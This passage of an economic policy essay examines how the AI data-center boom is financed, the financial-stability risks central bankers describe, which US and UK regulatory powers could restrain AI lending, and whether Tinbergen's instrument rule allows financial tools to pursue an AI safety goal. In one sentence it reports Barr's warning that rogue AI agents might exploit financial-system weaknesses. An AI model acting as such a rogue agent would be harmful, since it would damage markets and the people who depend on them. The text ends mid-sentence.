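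If the laboratory finds enough paying customers, the stake keeps its value, and the chipmaker has simply helped a good customer get started. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion, which turns its $6 billion profit into a $4 billion loss, the cost of making the chips. Until then, investors who looked only at sales would have overestimated demand for chips.

In a speech in Milan on November 16, Barr said cloud companies and chipmakers had invested a cumulative total of more than $100 billion in the equity of AI laboratories and cloud start-ups. He called this a small share of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the companies receiving the money. Those companies will eventually have to replace it with revenue from customers, though selling shares to the public can delay this. Anthropic planned to list its shares three days after the speech, according to Asianet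 Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

### Barr's concern about borrowed shares

Barr's Milan speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), was the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year. Richter (2026), who quotes it at length on his website Wolf Street, lists ten risks from it. Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses," because the boom still rested on a limited amount of debt, and he was more worried about investors who had borrowed to buy shares.

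A hedge fund shows how this could go wrong. It has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million to buy AI shares, so its holdings are five times its own money. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the holdings are worth $45 million, the debt is still $40 million and the fund has only $5 million of its own left. To get back to five times its own money, it must sell $20 million of shares. In general, a fund with its own money *E* and leverage *λ* must sell

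*λ(λ − 1) × d × E*

after prices fall by a fraction *d*. Those sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell. Hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, though a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

This danger exists even if nobody defaults on a data-center loan. A company's share price could fall far enough to start the selling even if the company built entirely from its own profits. Large banks would be affected mainly as lenders to the funds. Barr thought the banks' high capital levels would help contain the damage, but he wanted supervisors to keep watching the banks' exposure to clients with big positions in AI.

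A fall in share prices could also harm the wider economy. Companies would invest less, which would directly reduce output, and households that had lost wealth would spend less. Barr pointed out that share prices could fall even if AI transforms the economy, because investors may have to wait longer for their profits than they expected. If they do, much of what they paid for will lose value. Newer chips may soon make today's chips obsolete. Substations and power lines last longer, but some may stand idle for years, as much of the fiber-optic cable laid in the 1990s did.

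CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* focuses on a different part of the speech. Barr warned that traders using similar AI models might all sell at once, that agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs, and that rogue agents might exploit weaknesses in the financial system. These risks come from the use of AI rather than how companies pay for it, so they could arise even if data centers carried no debt.

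### Where central bankers disagree

CNews' *ФРС США* (2026) relays interviews in which several of Barr's colleagues had already discussed the borrowing with Reuters in August. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, found the pace and scale of AI investment worrying and wanted the Fed to track the warning signs in one place. Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed asked whether the contracts linking data centers, power suppliers and local communities had become overextended. He saw some resemblance to the mortgage market before 2008 and wondered if the industry was becoming too big to fail.

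John Williams of the New York Fed disagreed. In The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), he said he did not see a bubble, because companies with high earnings were managing the additional debt. He attributed the swings in share prices to investors trying to estimate benefits that nobody can yet measure.

Almost a year earlier, in December 2025, the Bank of England said it expected more than $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years, according to El Balad's *بنك إنجلترا يحذر من تقييمات مرتفعة لأسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي وتزايد الديون*. The Bank warned that if asset prices fell, the growing links between AI companies and credit markets could increase losses on loans. The yearly price of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen in about four months from under 0.4 percent of the amount insured to about 1.2 percent. An insurer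 who expected to lose 60 percent of the debt in a default would break even at that price if the yearly chance of default were 2 percent. The true chance was probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk.

When the Bank warned about data-center borrowing in November 2026, it also set out plans to lower some British lenders' capital requirements, so it evidently did not think the danger meant every bank needed more capital.

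In *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees found that private credit funds charged AI companies about as much as other borrowers, even though shareholders were betting on extraordinary growth. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank's vice president, Boris Vujčić, pointed to a broader set of risks, namely changes in how AI companies raise money, dependence on a few technology providers, and cyberattacks.

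These officials mostly agree on which companies owe what, but differ on whether the financially strong ones would stay strong in a downturn. Williams's argument holds if the cloud companies keep earning enough from their other businesses to pay for leases they no longer need. Schmid's concern is more persuasive if disappointment over AI would reduce the guarantors' profits. Williams is probably right about a cloud company with many customers outside AI, but a chipmaker that depends on AI for most of its sales is less secure.

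### Higher prices now, productivity later

The build-out can threaten price stability even if every borrower repays. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, counted about 850 data centers under construction worldwide in June 2026, at a total cost of about $7 trillion, according to CNews. Their builders compete with other industries for chips, copper, transformers and electricians. Once open, the data centers need a lot of electricity, and utilities can take years to add power plants and lines.

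When supply is slow to respond, a modest increase in demand can raise prices a lot. To a first approximation,

*percentage price rise = D / (s + b)*,

where *D* is the percentage increase in demand at the old price, and *s* and *b* are the percentages by which sellers produce more and buyers use less when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose data centers add 5 percent to electricity demand, *s* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3. The price then rises by 10 percent. If electricity makes up 2.5 percent of household spending, consumer prices rise by 0.25 percent.

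A single increase of that size would not be lasting inflation. Central banks often tolerate such an increase because higher interest rates cannot add to the supply of electricity. They have more reason to act if demand keeps growing faster than supply, or if workers win higher wages to cover their higher bills. Rugaber reported that many Fed officials blamed data-center construction for accelerating price increases.

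Warsh, by contrast, expects AI to help hold inflation down. Both sides can be right about different years, because companies buy the chips before the chips make anyone more productive. Barr took roughly this view in February. InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* (2026) reports that he warned of near-term inflation and did not think AI would justify lower interest rates.

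Even if Warsh is right about inflation, lower rates do not necessarily follow. Economists use the name r-star for the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) has a box on how transformative AI might affect it. In a common textbook model,

*r\* = ρ + θg*,

where *g* is long-run growth, *ρ* measures how impatient people are to spend, and *θ* how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. People who expect to be richer later save less today, while companies want to invest more, so the rate that balances saving and investment goes up. If *θ* is 1 and AI raises growth from 2 to 3 percent, r-star rises by 1 percentage point. A half-point fall in inflation would then still leave the appropriate policy rate half a point higher than before.

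AI construction may have contributed to the inflation that led the Fed to raise its benchmark rate in September 2026, but there were other possible causes. The BIS report estimates, for example, that the effect of an oil supply shock on inflation depends on the labor market, public finances and inflation expectations. Yicai reported in a November 12 headline that Wall Street was raising its interest-rate forecasts, with two more increases possible by the end of March 2027. The Fed scheduled its last meeting of 2026 for December 8 and 9.

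Higher rates could in turn set off the losses that worry Barr. A simple formula for the price of a share is *dividend / (r − g)*, where *r* is the return that investors demand and *g* is the growth they expect in the dividend. With *r* at 8 percent and *g* at 5 percent, a share that pays $3 is worth $100. If *r* rises to 9 percent, it is worth $75. Shares in companies whose large profits are expected far in the future are especially sensitive to *r*. Eleven of the New York Fed's 23 contacts were worried about higher long-term interest rates.

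### The evidence against a bubble

A bubble means that prices have risen well beyond what future earnings can justify, so share prices alone cannot establish that one exists. Over the past year the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, became cheaper relative to the profits analysts expect, because their forecasts rose faster than prices, but it was still expensive by historical standards. The extra return investors demanded for holding shares instead of safe bonds was also near the low end of its historical range, which left little allowance for bad news. The forecasts are also in doubt, because some of the sales behind them depend on money that suppliers have invested in their own customers.

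The largest companies' profits are stronger evidence against a threat to financial stability. The Fed compares the current build-out with the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. It thinks cumulative investment may soon surpass the total from that boom. But at least until 2026, the cloud companies needed less debt than the telecommunications companies for similar spending, because their existing businesses produced strong cash flow. They could therefore survive years of disappointing returns that would have bankrupted a telecommunications start-up.

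The large companies' profits do less to support the weaker companies around them. Barr observed that the cost of capital had risen significantly for the companies that depend most on outside funding, and that they were turning to more complex loans secured on assets such as chips. A guarantee from a large company makes such a loan safer, but a lender without one has to rely on the borrower's revenue and the resale value of the chips.

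Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds the build-out less than half as large as the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of the economy in 2005. The Irish Times also considers $800 billion of debt too little to cause a crash like the one in 2008, but expresses more concern about off-balance-sheet commitments. The size of a boom helps indicate how much investors could lose, but the damage in 2008 also depended on how much banks had borrowed to hold mortgage securities. The banks' current capital levels are therefore as reassuring as Slok's comparison, while the hedge funds' leverage is a reason for caution.

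Barr acknowledged that the boom might continue and that customers might use everything companies are now building "and then some". A market correction would not mean that the technology had failed. Many railway companies went bankrupt after laying tracks that trains continued to use, and the internet kept growing after the share prices of internet companies collapsed in 2000. Similarly, investors in AI could lose a great deal of money even if new owners bought their data centers and kept using them to train models.

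## How far a financial-stability reason would let regulators slow AI

Restraining overinvestment in AI would be ordinary financial regulation, and so within regulators' mandates, because losses on data centers could reach savers and borrowers who never chose to bet on AI. Supervisors can demand more capital against shaky office loans without being accused of making policy on offices, and they could do the same for data center loans without having an opinion about AI safety. But financial stability justifies only as much restraint as the financial system needs, which may not slow AI much.

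### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

Judge first notes that borrowers owe fixed payments but their future revenue is uncertain. He cites an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the roughly $750 billion the largest cloud companies are investing in 2026 must bring in about $1.5 trillion from customers over the life of the equipment. Judge also says chips are effectively unusable after three to five years, so a lender's collateral may lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan.

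He also thinks that in a panic the Fed would come under enormous pressure to support nonbank lenders and data-center debt, and that bailing out both Wall Street and AI would probably destroy what remains of its independence. Lastra and Warsh also fear a loss of central bank independence, but from taking on too much, whereas Judge fears it would come from overlooking a danger within the Fed's mandate. He names no tool for slowing AI.

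In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) goes further, though he addresses most of his proposals to Congress. He would ban circular equity financing if it helps cause a crash, ban large debt deals that hide where the money comes from, and make companies disclose how they finance every data center. He writes that the first ban "wouldn't kill off investment in AI", because chip and cloud companies would pay their surplus profits to shareholders, many of whom might put the money back into AI through diversified portfolios. He also wants governments to keep funding AI research that companies abandon, and to consider buying bankrupt data centers cheaply to create a public cloud, which would keep much of the computing capacity in use.

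Some lawmakers want regulators to use their existing powers. In a January 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren and others asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have the Financial Stability Oversight Council formally investigate AI debt and address the risks it finds (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They complained that the Council had spent 2025 coordinating deregulation. West (2026) told the committee in June that the AI industry's complex and opaque financing needs stronger oversight from financial regulators and Congress.

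Joao Gomes, the finance professor who wrote the Fortune commentary, agrees that financial stability should sometimes come first. But he wants better data and models, and says central bankers "have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding". Other officials have seen less need to act. CNA's *Fed's Jefferson* reports that Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, was reassured in November 2025 by AI companies' limited use of debt, and said he would watch whether it grew. Their use of debt has since grown a great deal, so that reason for calm is now weaker.

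### Powers and their legal triggers

Each of the main US powers has a different legal trigger. The table starts with the mildest.

| Power | Legal trigger | Possible use on AI finance |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The Office of Financial Research finds in writing that it needs a financial company's data | Find out who holds the debt |
| Stress tests | A bank's size, generally $250 billion or more in assets | Estimate losses from an AI crash and set capital accordingly |
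| Supervisory guidance | A safety and soundness concern; an enforcement order requires an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law | Discourage weakly secured loans |
| Concentration limits | Exposure to one borrower exceeds a fixed share of the bank's capital | Cap lending to one company and its dependents |
| Capital add-ons | One bank's particular circumstances, or a new rule for all banks | Make AI loans more expensive |
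| Countercyclical buffer | Vulnerabilities across the financial system are meaningfully above normal | Make all bank lending more expensive |
| Oversight Council recommendation | A financial activity could spread serious problems among firms or markets | Press an agency to tighten its standards |
| Oversight Council designation | A nonbank financial company could threaten US financial stability | Put a large private lender under Fed supervision |

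Data collection is the easiest step to justify because it restrains nobody. The Next Web's *The Fed can't agree on how worried to be* reports Mary Daly's point that many AI commitments are still only announcements, which makes actual spending hard to judge. The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that Congress created in 2010, can subpoena financial companies. It could use that power to demand a private credit fund's loan records, but not to ask a chip designer about its guarantees.

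A stress test can do more, because the results help determine how much capital each large bank must hold. The Fed chooses the scenario, and it could assume that AI shares halve and several data-center tenants stop paying. A bank with many data-center loans might then have to raise capital or lend less. The Fed can also run a scenario that doesn't affect capital requirements, as it did in 2025 when it tested how large banks would cope with losses at nonbank lenders and the failure of five large hedge funds.

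The limits on concentration apply to borrowers rather than industries. A national bank may generally lend one borrower no more than 15 percent of its capital, plus another 10 percent if that additional amount is secured by collateral the bank could readily sell, which excludes data centers. Regulators treat two borrowers as one if both depend on the same source of repayment and neither could repay without it. Two special-purpose companies that lease their only buildings to the same cloud company might therefore have to share one limit, which would be $15 billion for a bank with $100 billion of capital.

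No similar law caps a bank's lending to the whole AI industry. The nearest precedent is the 2006 guidance on commercial property, in which regulators named levels of lending that would draw closer scrutiny, such as construction lending equal to a bank's entire capital. The regulators stressed that these levels were not limits. Regulators could publish similar levels for data centers, and banks would probably stay below them to avoid scrutiny.

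The countercyclical buffer is the tool regulators designed for credit booms. The Fed can set it at up to 2.5 percent of large banks' risk-weighted assets, but has never raised it above zero. The buffer applies to nearly all private lending in the country. If officials raised it only because of AI, a bakery's loan would need more capital too, and borrowers with no connection to AI would face higher costs.

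An agency that receives a recommendation from the Oversight Council must adopt it or explain in writing within 90 days why it has not. Designation is stronger, but it applies only to companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 percent of their assets in them. A large private lender could qualify, but Nvidia could not, even if its guarantees were big enough to disrupt the credit markets.

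One stronger power lets the Fed order a very large bank or a designated company to restrict or end an activity, if the firm poses a "grave threat" to US financial stability and two-thirds of the Council agrees. The Fed could in theory use this to make a bank stop lending to AI companies, but it would have to show that the bank itself was the threat, not just that the borrowers' models were dangerous.

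British law is narrower in a different way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can direct regulators to raise capital requirements for particular types of loan, but only for property loans and loans to other financial firms. A loan secured on a data center might count as a commercial property loan, but an unsecured loan to an AI laboratory would not fall into either category.

### What a higher capital charge would slow

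Raising the risk weight on data-center loans is the most direct way to make them more expensive. The additional yearly cost for each dollar lent is

*k × Δw × s*,

where *k* is the required capital ratio, *Δw* the increase in the risk weight and *s* the gap between what a bank pays for equity and what it pays for debt. Take a $1 billion loan and a ratio of 10.5 percent, which is the basic 8 percent minimum plus a 2.5 percent buffer. Raising the weight from 100 to 150 percent adds $52.5 million of equity. If equity costs 8 percentage points more than debt, this costs the bank $4.2 million a year, or 0.42 percent of the loan.

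That is probably an overestimate. Banks can meet part of the 10.5 percent with instruments that cost less than shares. Shareholders may also accept a lower return from a bank with more equity, because it is safer. A bank that already holds more capital than it needs might not raise its price at all.

Even the full 0.42 points would rarely stop a project that its backers believe in. Suppose the $1 billion pays for an entire data center and half of it goes on chips that last five years. The chips would lose $100 million of value a year, about 24 times the $4.2 million in additional interest. If tenants want the capacity, the owner can pass on the extra interest or absorb it.

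The charge would matter more to weak borrowers, but investors already demand far more than that from them for risk. The Senate Banking Committee letter reports that in November 2025 the yearly cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, rose to around 6.4 percent of the amount insured. A project that lenders will still fund at such prices is unlikely to fail because of another 0.42 percentage points.

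Regulators could choose a much higher risk weight, but competition from other lenders limits how much it would raise the borrower's cost. Suppose a private credit fund would make the same loan for 1 percentage point more than a bank charges. In the example, a risk weight of about 219 percent would eliminate the bank's price advantage. Above that level, the loan would move to the fund, so the rule could add at most 1 point to the borrower's cost.

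Much of the money would not come from bank loans. According to 2025 projections in the letter, spending on data centers would total nearly $3 trillion by 2028, with technology companies providing about $1.4 trillion from their own cash and private credit funds another $800 billion.

### The leveraged lending guidance

American regulators have already tried to discourage one kind of corporate lending during a boom. In March 2013 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to fund buyouts. Lending standards had weakened as the market recovered from the financial crisis. The agencies wanted banks to check that borrowers could repay, and warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) would raise concerns in most industries.

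The agencies were protecting the financial system as well as individual banks. Banks sell most of these loans to other investors, and the agencies warned in the guidance that badly made loans could create risks for the system even after a bank had sold them. A regulator worried about data-center debt might make a similar argument today.

In a 2017 paper on what they called the "revolving door of risk", Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the New York Fed found that banks responded little to the guidance at first. After the agencies clarified it in November 2014, the large banks under the closest supervision cut their leveraged lending most. Nonbank lenders took a larger share of the market. They also borrowed more from banks, apparently in part to fund those loans, so some of the risk returned to the banks.

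The guidance had a clearer effect on who made the loans than on how much companies borrowed. In November 2018 the Fed reported that the share of new large loans going to companies with debt above six times earnings had passed its 2007 and 2014 peaks. The guidance had not ended the boom, though borrowing might have grown even faster without it.

The guidance also had a legal weakness. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them with a majority vote in each house and the president's signature. The three agencies had treated the guidance as advice and had not sent it. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether they should have. In October 2017 the office concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Act.

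Congress did not overturn the guidance, but supervisors soon relaxed it. In early 2018 Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said banks could depart from it as long as they remained safe and sound. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance in December 2025, saying it had been too restrictive and had pushed lending to firms that bank regulators don't oversee. The Fed did not join that announcement.

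Similar guidance on data-center loans would probably have the same weaknesses. Nonbank lenders have kept gaining share, so they could again make the loans that banks refused. Congress could also reject the guidance. If the agencies wrote it gently enough to pass as advice, banks might ignore it, as they largely ignored the earlier guidance between March 2013 and November 2014.

A handful of cloud companies provide the leases and guarantees behind much of the data-center debt, while thousands of companies take out leveraged loans. Supervisors could therefore track those commitments more easily than they could track every buyout. This would help them measure the risk, but would not stop a private fund from lending.

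### Raising rates against a boom

Interest rates are harder to avoid. In a 2013 speech Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, said that monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks", because a higher rate affects private funds as well as banks. A central bank "leans against the wind" when it sets rates higher than inflation and employment require in order to restrain a boom in credit or asset prices. The alternative is to wait for the boom to end and then limit the damage.

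Supporters of leaning against financial booms argue that a crash can leave people out of work for years, so a central bank with an employment goal should accept some harm now to make one less likely. The mandate does not obviously forbid this, since the Fed holds that its two goals depend on a stable financial system. But it is difficult to show that the lower risk of a crash justifies the immediate harm.

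Suppose a rate increase raises unemployment by half a percentage point for two years, and a crisis would raise it by 5 points for two years. The increase is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the crisis by at least 10 percentage points. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, made a much fuller calculation of this kind in 2017. He found that the harm from raising rates to guard against a crisis usually exceeded the benefits by a wide margin, because higher rates did little to reduce the probability or severity of a crisis.

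Sweden's central bank raised its interest rate from 0.25 to 2 percent in 2010 and 2011, partly because it worried about household debt. Inflation then fell far below the 2 percent target, and by 2015 the bank had cut its rate below zero. The episode shows how a central bank can miss its primary goal while pursuing another. It does not prove that raising rates to contain debt always fails, because, as the bank's defenders point out, the bank also expected a stronger recovery than the country got.

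Central banks would find it difficult to slow an AI boom by raising interest rates. Another percentage point may hardly affect investors who expect very high returns, but it will affect home buyers. Capital Economics argues in *Should central banks do more about the "AI bubble"?* that bubbles are hard to identify and that central banks cannot easily manage share prices without unwanted side effects.

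Gomes adds that higher rates could damage future productivity. He cites a 2018 paper by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto in which monetary policy affects how much companies invest in new technology. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, largely resisted pressure to raise rates, and unemployment kept falling while inflation stayed low. Gomes fears that if high rates drove the AI industry abroad, it might not return when rates fell. Some AI safety advocates would welcome less AI investment in the United States, but the industry's move abroad would be a problem for them too if it trained the same models there.

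Fed officials are debating which interest rate suits an economy that uses AI, not whether to make AI scarcer. *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon* (Mena and Towfighi, 2026) reports that Warsh wanted the Fed to repeat Greenspan's leap of faith, while Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed thought, like Barr, that AI might call for higher rates. The chair also has only one of the 12 votes on the rate-setting committee, so he could not use rates for or against the industry on his own.

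Fed officials who favored further rate increases after September 2026 did not cite the AI boom as their reason. Mint's *Fed’s Bowman Warns of Stock Correction If AI Bets Don’t Pan Out* reports that Waller suggested a half-point increase in December because of inflation. Bowman warned that disappointing returns on AI could bring down stocks, but she based her case for an increase on prices and the labor market. According to Asianet Newsable, Barr said in his Milan speech that policymakers "do not target levels of financial markets".

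Barr was describing the Fed's practice, and no statute contains those words. The committee could still raise rates because an AI boom was driving up prices, or argue that the boom threatened future employment. It would have much more trouble justifying an increase meant to lower AI share prices, and its goals would provide no basis for one meant to reduce training runs.

### Where the financial reason runs out

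A financial-stability mandate is about keeping the financial system resilient, and a resilient system can finance AI at any speed. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of data-center loans and a stress test shows that it could lose $6 billion on them. If the bank raises another $6 billion of capital, its supervisor may have no objection. If the bank then doubles both its lending and the capital it holds against those losses, the supervisor may still have no objection, even though twice as much construction is under way. An official who wanted to slow AI would need another reason to refuse.

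The mandate also gives regulators no reason to restrain a financially safe borrower that builds dangerous models. According to the Senate Banking Committee letter, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost around 6.4 percent a year when insuring Microsoft's cost about 0.34 percent. Those prices reflect how likely each company is to repay and have little to do with what anyone trains on its machines. A rule based on credit risk would therefore restrict CoreWeave the most and barely affect Microsoft. If CoreWeave then sold its data centers to a richer company, lenders would be safer, but the same chips would keep running.

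In a bust, the mandate also shifts from restraining lending to supporting it. Since 2010 US law has required bank regulators to seek capital requirements that rise when the economy expands and fall when it contracts. Officials likewise release the countercyclical buffer when losses arrive, so that banks can keep lending. Capital Economics expects central banks to respond to a crash mainly with emergency liquidity, tighter regulation and possibly lower interest rates. The emergency liquidity and lower rates would make it easier for surviving AI companies to borrow.

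Judge points out that the Fed supported money-market funds in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. If it did the same for data-center debt to protect lenders, it would also keep AI projects going that the market was shutting down. Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse to bail out AI companies or the financial firms that backed them and, if the government does provide relief, to demand something for the public in return, such as shares in the companies.

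## Whether financial instruments fit an AI safety goal

A legislature could settle the question of authority by making AI safety one of a financial regulator's goals. The regulator would still need tools that served the new goal without making it miss the old ones. In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent tools as it has goals, and economists still use this rule to judge whether a central bank has too many goals for its tools.

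### One instrument for each target

Economists usually take a government's policy as given and predict the results. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, instead starts with the results a government wants, such as a certain rate of inflation, and solves for the taxes or interest rates that would produce them. The desired results are the government's targets, and the things it controls are its instruments. As in algebra, meeting two conditions generally takes two unknowns, so a government needs at least as many independent instruments as targets. If it has too few, its policy is inconsistent, because reaching one target means missing another. If it has too many, its policy is indeterminate until it states its aims more exactly.

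The instruments have to be independent because two tools that affect every target in the same proportions are equivalent to one. For example, a capital buffer on all bank lending slows the whole economy much as a higher interest rate does, so a central bank that wanted to slow AI and little else would gain almost nothing by adding the buffer.

Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, argued that policymakers should pair each instrument with the target on which it has the most influence, compared with the other instruments. He considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment and balanced payments with the rest of the world. Its interest rate and its budget both affect spending at home, but the interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so it has relatively more effect on payments. Mundell concluded that the country should use the interest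 rate for payments and the budget for employment. If it did the opposite, each correction would worsen the other problem, and the country would move further from both targets.

### An example with two targets

In a hypothetical example, a central bank wants to lower inflation by 0.5 percentage points, and the legislature has also told it to cut AI investment by 30 percent. Each percentage point added to the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and AI investment by 3 percent. A one-point increase would therefore meet the inflation goal but fall far short of the AI goal. Cutting AI investment by 30 percent would take a 10-point increase, which would lower inflation by 5 points, ten times the intended reduction.

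Now suppose the bank also has a selective credit charge, a fee on loans and bonds that finance AI. Each unit of the charge lowers AI investment by 10 percent. It also lowers inflation by 0.1 points, because builders buy less copper and electricity. If *r* is the rate increase and *c* the number of units of the charge, the bank has to solve

*0.5r + 0.1c = 0.5*

*3r + 10c = 30*.

The bank meets both targets with a rate increase of about 0.43 points and a charge of about 2.87 units. The rate increase is less than half of what the bank would have needed if it had targeted inflation alone, because the charge provides more than half of the needed reduction in inflation. Home buyers would be better off than if the bank had ignored AI.

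Mundell's principle matters if different officials control the two tools. Suppose one official sets the rate to reach the inflation target, another sets the charge to reach the AI target, and they take turns. The first raises the rate by 1 point, and the second sets the charge at 2.7 units. The first then reduces the rate increase to 0.46 points, and the second raises the charge to 2.86 units. These settings are already close to the solution, although the officials haven't coordinated.

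If the two officials swap targets, the one who sets the interest rate raises it by 10 points to reach the AI target. The other then has to turn the charge into a subsidy of 45 units to undo the resulting fall in inflation. The subsidy increases AI investment so much that the rate increase has to go to 160 points. A central bank and a separate AI authority could therefore work well together, but only if the central bank kept the interest rate for inflation and the AI authority had the selective tool.

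### How much a rate increase slows AI in practice

Nobody knows the real figure for the 3 percent in the example, and two Fed chairs have disagreed about it. Fortune (2025) reports that Jerome Powell did not think spending on data centers was "especially interest-sensitive", because companies based it on long-run assessments. A year later, Warsh said he was skeptical that higher rates would have no effect on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle*, he pointed out that borrowing costs for some riskier companies had jumped since the Fed raised rates in September 2026.

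Past investment trends give Powell some support. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* points out that business investment rose throughout 2022 and 2023 even as the Fed raised rates. But AI companies now borrow much more than they did then, so they may be more sensitive to rates.

Tinbergen would have expected the figure to be hard to estimate. In his Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models* (1970), he recalled that his attempts to explain swings in investment never had much success. He thought one reason was that so few people made the decisions that chance mattered a lot. The Dutch planning office eventually found it safer to ask industrialists what they intended to build. A handful of companies account for much of the spending on AI, so a central bank would probably also learn more from asking them than from a formula.

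The effect may not be steady either. Hindustan Times quotes Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed adviser, as saying that the boom has a breaking point, after which spending could weaken more than the Fed's models predict. Higher rates affect the weakest borrowers first and large, cash-rich companies last, so several increases might seem to do little before credit conditions suddenly worsen. An official who aimed to cut AI investment by 30 percent could easily end up cutting it by 5 percent or 60 percent.

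Until then, other borrowers bear most of the cost. Economists in The Business Times' *Fed sees AI boom adding to inflation headache* expect higher rates to hurt small businesses, housing and consumers who rely on credit, while AI companies keep spending. The Minneapolis Fed finds that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the US economy since 2018, partly because housing's share has fallen while companies have invested heavily in data centers. Jonathan Pingle, chief US economist at the bank UBS, said it was "almost like the Fed needs two interest rates", one for the AI boom and one for everything else. His remark applies Tinbergen's rule to inflation alone, without AI safety as an added goal.

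### AI investment is not AI danger

The example assumed that the legislature wanted less AI investment, but AI safety advocates want to reduce danger. *Problems of planning economic policy* (Tinbergen, 1998) describes fixed numerical targets as a simplification. The real aim is people's welfare, but economists know too little about what would maximize it, so they assume that certain numbers will. This is tolerable for inflation because economists broadly agree that very high inflation does harm. Cutting total AI investment, however, could leave the danger unchanged or even increase it.

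Reducing an AI company's funding may not make the world safer, partly because the company chooses what to cut. If a laboratory that spends $9.5 billion on computing and $500 million on safety research lost 30 percent of its funding, it might halve its safety budget and cut computing by only 29 percent. It would then train smaller models but understand less about what they might do. Whether the world would be safer depends on whether the smaller size reduces risk more than the lost research increases it, and no one can determine that from the size of the cut.

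Cuts may also fall on harmless uses. Suppose frontier training accounts for a fifth of AI investment, and the rest goes to services such as transcribing doctors' notes. Companies could meet a target of a 30 percent cut in AI investment by reducing only those services and keep training at full speed. A charge on data-center loans would not prevent this, because the lender often doesn't know what tenants will run on the machines years later.

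If a funding cut forces weaker firms to close, the remaining laboratories might feel less pressure to skip tests to beat a rival, and governments would have fewer laboratories to watch. But the laboratories most dependent on outside money are not necessarily the most reckless. If a cautious one fails and a careless one with a rich parent company survives, the cut has made AI development less safe.

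Slower investment also does nothing about models that already exist. In The Standard's *AI, inflation push as top risks for 2027*, Fed governor Lisa Cook explains that officials traditionally looked past supply shocks because tighter policy would not affect oil prices or a war but could slow employment. She thinks the best response may now differ, depending on the sectors involved. The old reasoning still applies to a trained model that criminals have stolen, since a higher interest rate would slow hiring without making the model less dangerous.

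The hardest problem is that officials could not tell whether they were succeeding. Mundell noted that policymakers can work out from the problems they observe which way to move their instruments, even if they don't know the exact solution. A central bank that underestimates inflation finds out within months and can raise rates again. Officials have no comparable agreed measure of AI danger. A year without a disaster could mean that the charge had worked, that there had been little danger to begin with, or that the danger was still growing.

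Officials could use a closer measure of the danger than total investment, such as the computing power used in the largest training runs or the results of safety tests. But an authority that could measure these reliably could also regulate them directly, and would have much less need to go through lenders.

### What the rule does not forbid

Critics of mandate creep can use Tinbergen's rule to show that one instrument cannot reliably hit two independent targets, but not that a regulator may never have two goals. The Bank of England, for example, has interest rates for inflation and capital requirements for financial stability. A legislature that gave a regulator a new goal would likewise satisfy the rule if it also provided a suitable new tool.

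A regulator with too few tools can still balance its goals. The Fed has to serve prices and employment largely with one interest rate, and Congress lets it decide how to weigh them when they conflict. In the example, a bank with no credit charge could compromise by raising the rate 2 points. Inflation would fall by 1 point, against a target of 0.5, and AI investment would fall by 6 percent, against a target of 30. The bank would miss both targets, but a legislature might still prefer this to ignoring AI altogether. It would be a poor compromise, though, because most of the harm would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI.

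The rule also matters less for a secondary objective like the ECB's, which applies only when two measures would control inflation equally well. A central bank could treat AI safety the same way without weakening its control of inflation, but it could then pursue AI safety only when it had such a choice.

Tinbergen's rule is therefore a strong argument against using the interest rate to slow AI, but a much weaker one against a selective tool. Such a tool is plausible, since central banks have used selective credit controls before. But the charge in the example is far stronger than a realistic capital requirement, which would add little to a data center's costs and push loans toward private lenders.

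### Models of a central bank with a climate goal

Economic models of central banks that take on climate change give some idea of how an AI goal might affect a central bank's other work. Some models put an emissions target into the bank's policy rule. Masciandaro and Russo, in *Monetary and macroprudential policies*, think such models make intervention look too attractive because they leave out the bank's relationship with the government. In their model, the government wants a greener economy but cannot change the bank's legal goals, so the bank pursues the climate aim through its existing tools.

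The bank tries to minimize

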